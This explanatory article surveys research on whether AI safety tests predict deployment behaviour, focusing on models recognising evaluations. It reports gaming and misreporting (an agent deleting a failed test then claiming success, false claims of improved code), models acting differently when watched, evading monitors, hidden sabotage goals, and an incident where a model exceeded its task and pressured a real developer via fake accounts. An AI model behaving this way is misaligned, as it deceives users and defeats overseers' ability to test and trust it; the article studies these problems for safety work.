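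The last row shows a much smaller relative reduction. It comes from an internal OpenAI test with realistic prompts, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have improved a user's code. OpenAI warns that this row was measured differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI also doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger. Still, the 14.2% is more relevant than the 0.4% to a company that wants to know how often its chatbot will mislead users.

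Even a perfect score would not settle how much covert actions in short scenarios tell us about scheming. When a reader asked about this online, one of the study's authors replied that willingness to take covert actions is a "very easy subset" of the overall problem. On this view, the study is most useful for ruling methods out, because a method that fails to eliminate detectable covert actions will not simply work on harder cases. If a method did eliminate them, it would still need to be tested on a model that plans over weeks, or one that takes no forbidden action until much later. The author thought that this approach couldn't be adapted to cover such cases.

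### Two policies that pass the same tests

Hobbhahn describes two policies that a model could have learned in training, either of which would do well on the evaluations. It could have learned not to lie, or to work out whether it is being tested for deception and be honest if it is. Langosco and colleagues faced the same problem with the coin and the right-hand end, but they could tell the two goals apart by moving the coin. Hobbhahn's two policies are harder to tell apart because a safety test is still a test after its designer changes its subject, its tools and the temptation it offers.

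The second policy requires *evaluation awareness*, which means that the model recognizes, whether or not it says so, that it may be under test. If a model follows that policy, a thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations it believes are tests.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers counted only clear statements, such as one saying that this was a test of the model's honesty, and excluded remarks that the situation might be a simulation.

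| Model and training | Mentions a test, before or early in training | Mentions a test, after or late in training |
|---|---|---|
| o3, anti-scheming training | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini, anti-scheming training | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| an experimental OpenAI model, reinforcement learning for capabilities only | 2.0% | 20.6% |

The increase is too small to explain the whole fall in covert actions. Even if every trained o3 run that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action, o3's covert action rate would have been at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still far below the 13.0% before training. For o4-mini, the same assumption gives at most 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. However, this calculation doesn't account for runs in which a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

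o3 takes fewer covert actions when it recognizes a test, but it still takes some. When the researchers removed passages that mentioned a test from its reasoning and let it continue from there, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%, according to Hobbhahn. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%.

An effect of this size matters little when the model mentions a test in few runs. If awareness lowers the rate of covert actions by 11 points in 2.3% of runs, it lowers the overall rate by only about a quarter of a point. In a model that recognized a test in 96% of runs, the same effect would lower the overall rate by more than 10 points.

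### Awareness in the models of 2026

That percentage is no longer far-fetched. Hobbhahn reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, reached 54% on the strict measure. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This measure is looser than Apollo Research's, since a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it.

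Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model has worked out. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. A low count of stated test awareness is therefore weaker evidence than it was for o3, though these tests don't show that models hide such awareness. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

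A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, as the LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. It could notice every test and still act exactly as it would elsewhere, which is how Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to act. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema objects that the report says almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

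Models can behave worse in safety tests than in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. In both settings, an agent on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. For example, an agent that believes the test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning it would otherwise respect.

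Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference to success rates. Naming the correct objective raised the rates substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a scenario that tempts a model to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results may be compatible, because a line about measuring behaviour gives a capable model a strong hint about the objective. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, tested one scenario chosen because it had been revealing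 before, and calls the result very tentative.

Across these studies, the size and even the direction of the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use depend on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test. A developer therefore can't apply a simple correction to test results, such as assuming that a model with high evaluation awareness is twice as bad in real use.

### Tests built from real traffic

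One way to address this problem is to build tests from real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI samples conversations that users have had with its released models and has an unreleased model respond in the same contexts. Because the prompts come from real people, they give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested.

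The test distribution is now close to the distribution of real use, so the sampling bounds apply to the failure rate developers care about. If the new model misleads users in 20 of 10,000 randomly sampled conversations, it probably does so in about 0.2% of that kind of traffic.

Some differences from deployment remain. The users in those conversations were replying to an older model and might have written something else to the new one. A more capable model also attracts uses that don't appear in the old conversations. Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots because their actions change the files and websites they work with, and someone has to simulate the consequences.

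The method is also poor at finding rare events. According to OpenAI's account of the anti-scheming study, models in current use have little opportunity to scheme in ways that would cause significant harm. If one conversation in 100,000 offers such an opportunity, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. Honeypot evaluations supply these opportunities through staged scenarios, but the staging is often what lets a model recognize the test.

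Developers can also study real use directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them, with a similar rate for evading monitors. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted. If the sessions were independent, chance would shift a rate of 2% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The sample came from a public dataset and the coding traffic of Zhang's organization, Transluce, so the larger uncertainty is whether it resembles coding work elsewhere.

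A study like Zhang's examines deployment directly, so researchers don't have to worry about whether a test resembles it. However, any harm has already happened by the time they measure it. Researchers can use such a study to check whether an earlier safety claim held up and to gather realistic material for the next test.

### When failures tell more than passes

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result much more than a bad one. If a model behaves well in a scenario it recognizes as a safety test, the result doesn't help decide between Hobbhahn's two policies, because a model following either one would do the same. But if the model sabotages the work even though it probably knows someone is watching, it has at least not learned to avoid sabotage reliably.

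Testers have begun to qualify the passes they report. When Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, says that Apollo Research therefore didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. UK AISI found that two other models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called this encouraging, but said that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the results. It also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, a warning sign that appeared despite awareness of the test.

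An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss a test failure on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

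AISI then studied the model in simulated copies of the original test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that its surroundings are fake can do real harm, even if it would have acted differently had it known they were real.

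A failed test shows that a behaviour is possible under certain conditions, but not how often it happens in use. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in evaluations than in production, so a failure rate from those tests would overstate the danger. A failure can also come from a faulty test, though testers should be slow to assume so. When peralice reviewed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, many looked at first like grader errors, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions falsely.

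Passing a safety test would be stronger evidence of how a model behaves in deployment if testers could detect or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to do this, since a deceptive model that recognizes tests could look harmless in them and act differently afterwards. Such access lets testers look for awareness that the model doesn't state, or alter its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes, instead of relying largely on what it writes.

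XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the July incident. It also reports that Anthropic and AISI, which investigated the incident, disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement, and they can't determine this from the models' behaviour alone.

### Evidence that alignment can carry over widely

Several results are evidence against the view that safety training teaches models only to pass tests, and nothing above shows that it fails to generalize.

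In the anti-scheming study, the models' stated awareness of being tested can account for only part of the fall in covert actions, and the trained models usually gave the written principles as their reason for being honest. Deception also fell on prompts like those of real users, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Beneficial-trait training improved behaviour on most of the evaluations that OpenAI had built from real use, though by less than on the other evaluations.

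The effect also persisted after further training. Apollo Research reports that anti-scheming training cut o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%, and that additional training for skills such as coding raised it only to 0.8%. Hobbhahn adds that this additional training used more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. However, the model then cited the principles less often, in 65.8% of cases instead of 81.5%, and began to treat them more as suggestions than as rules.

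In a harder experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have the hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The model also became more likely to take covert actions unrelated to that goal. They then applied the usual anti-scheming training, which they had not designed for this goal. Sabotage became much rarer, and when the model still attempted it, it tended to do so openly. In a few runs, Hobbhahn says, it announced its plan beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. The researchers could still find prompts that brought back the secret sabotage.

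These results show that training on narrow examples can change a model's behaviour across many new situations and can partly override an existing goal. They make it more plausible that an assistant trained to be honest in one field will be honest in another. A developer can't use them to predict how the assistant will behave when a condition that was the same in every test changes, such as when it believes that nobody is checking. The model with the hidden goal didn't resist its retraining, because the researchers never tried to make it do so. A model that recognized it was being retrained could have given the rewarded answers and kept its goal.
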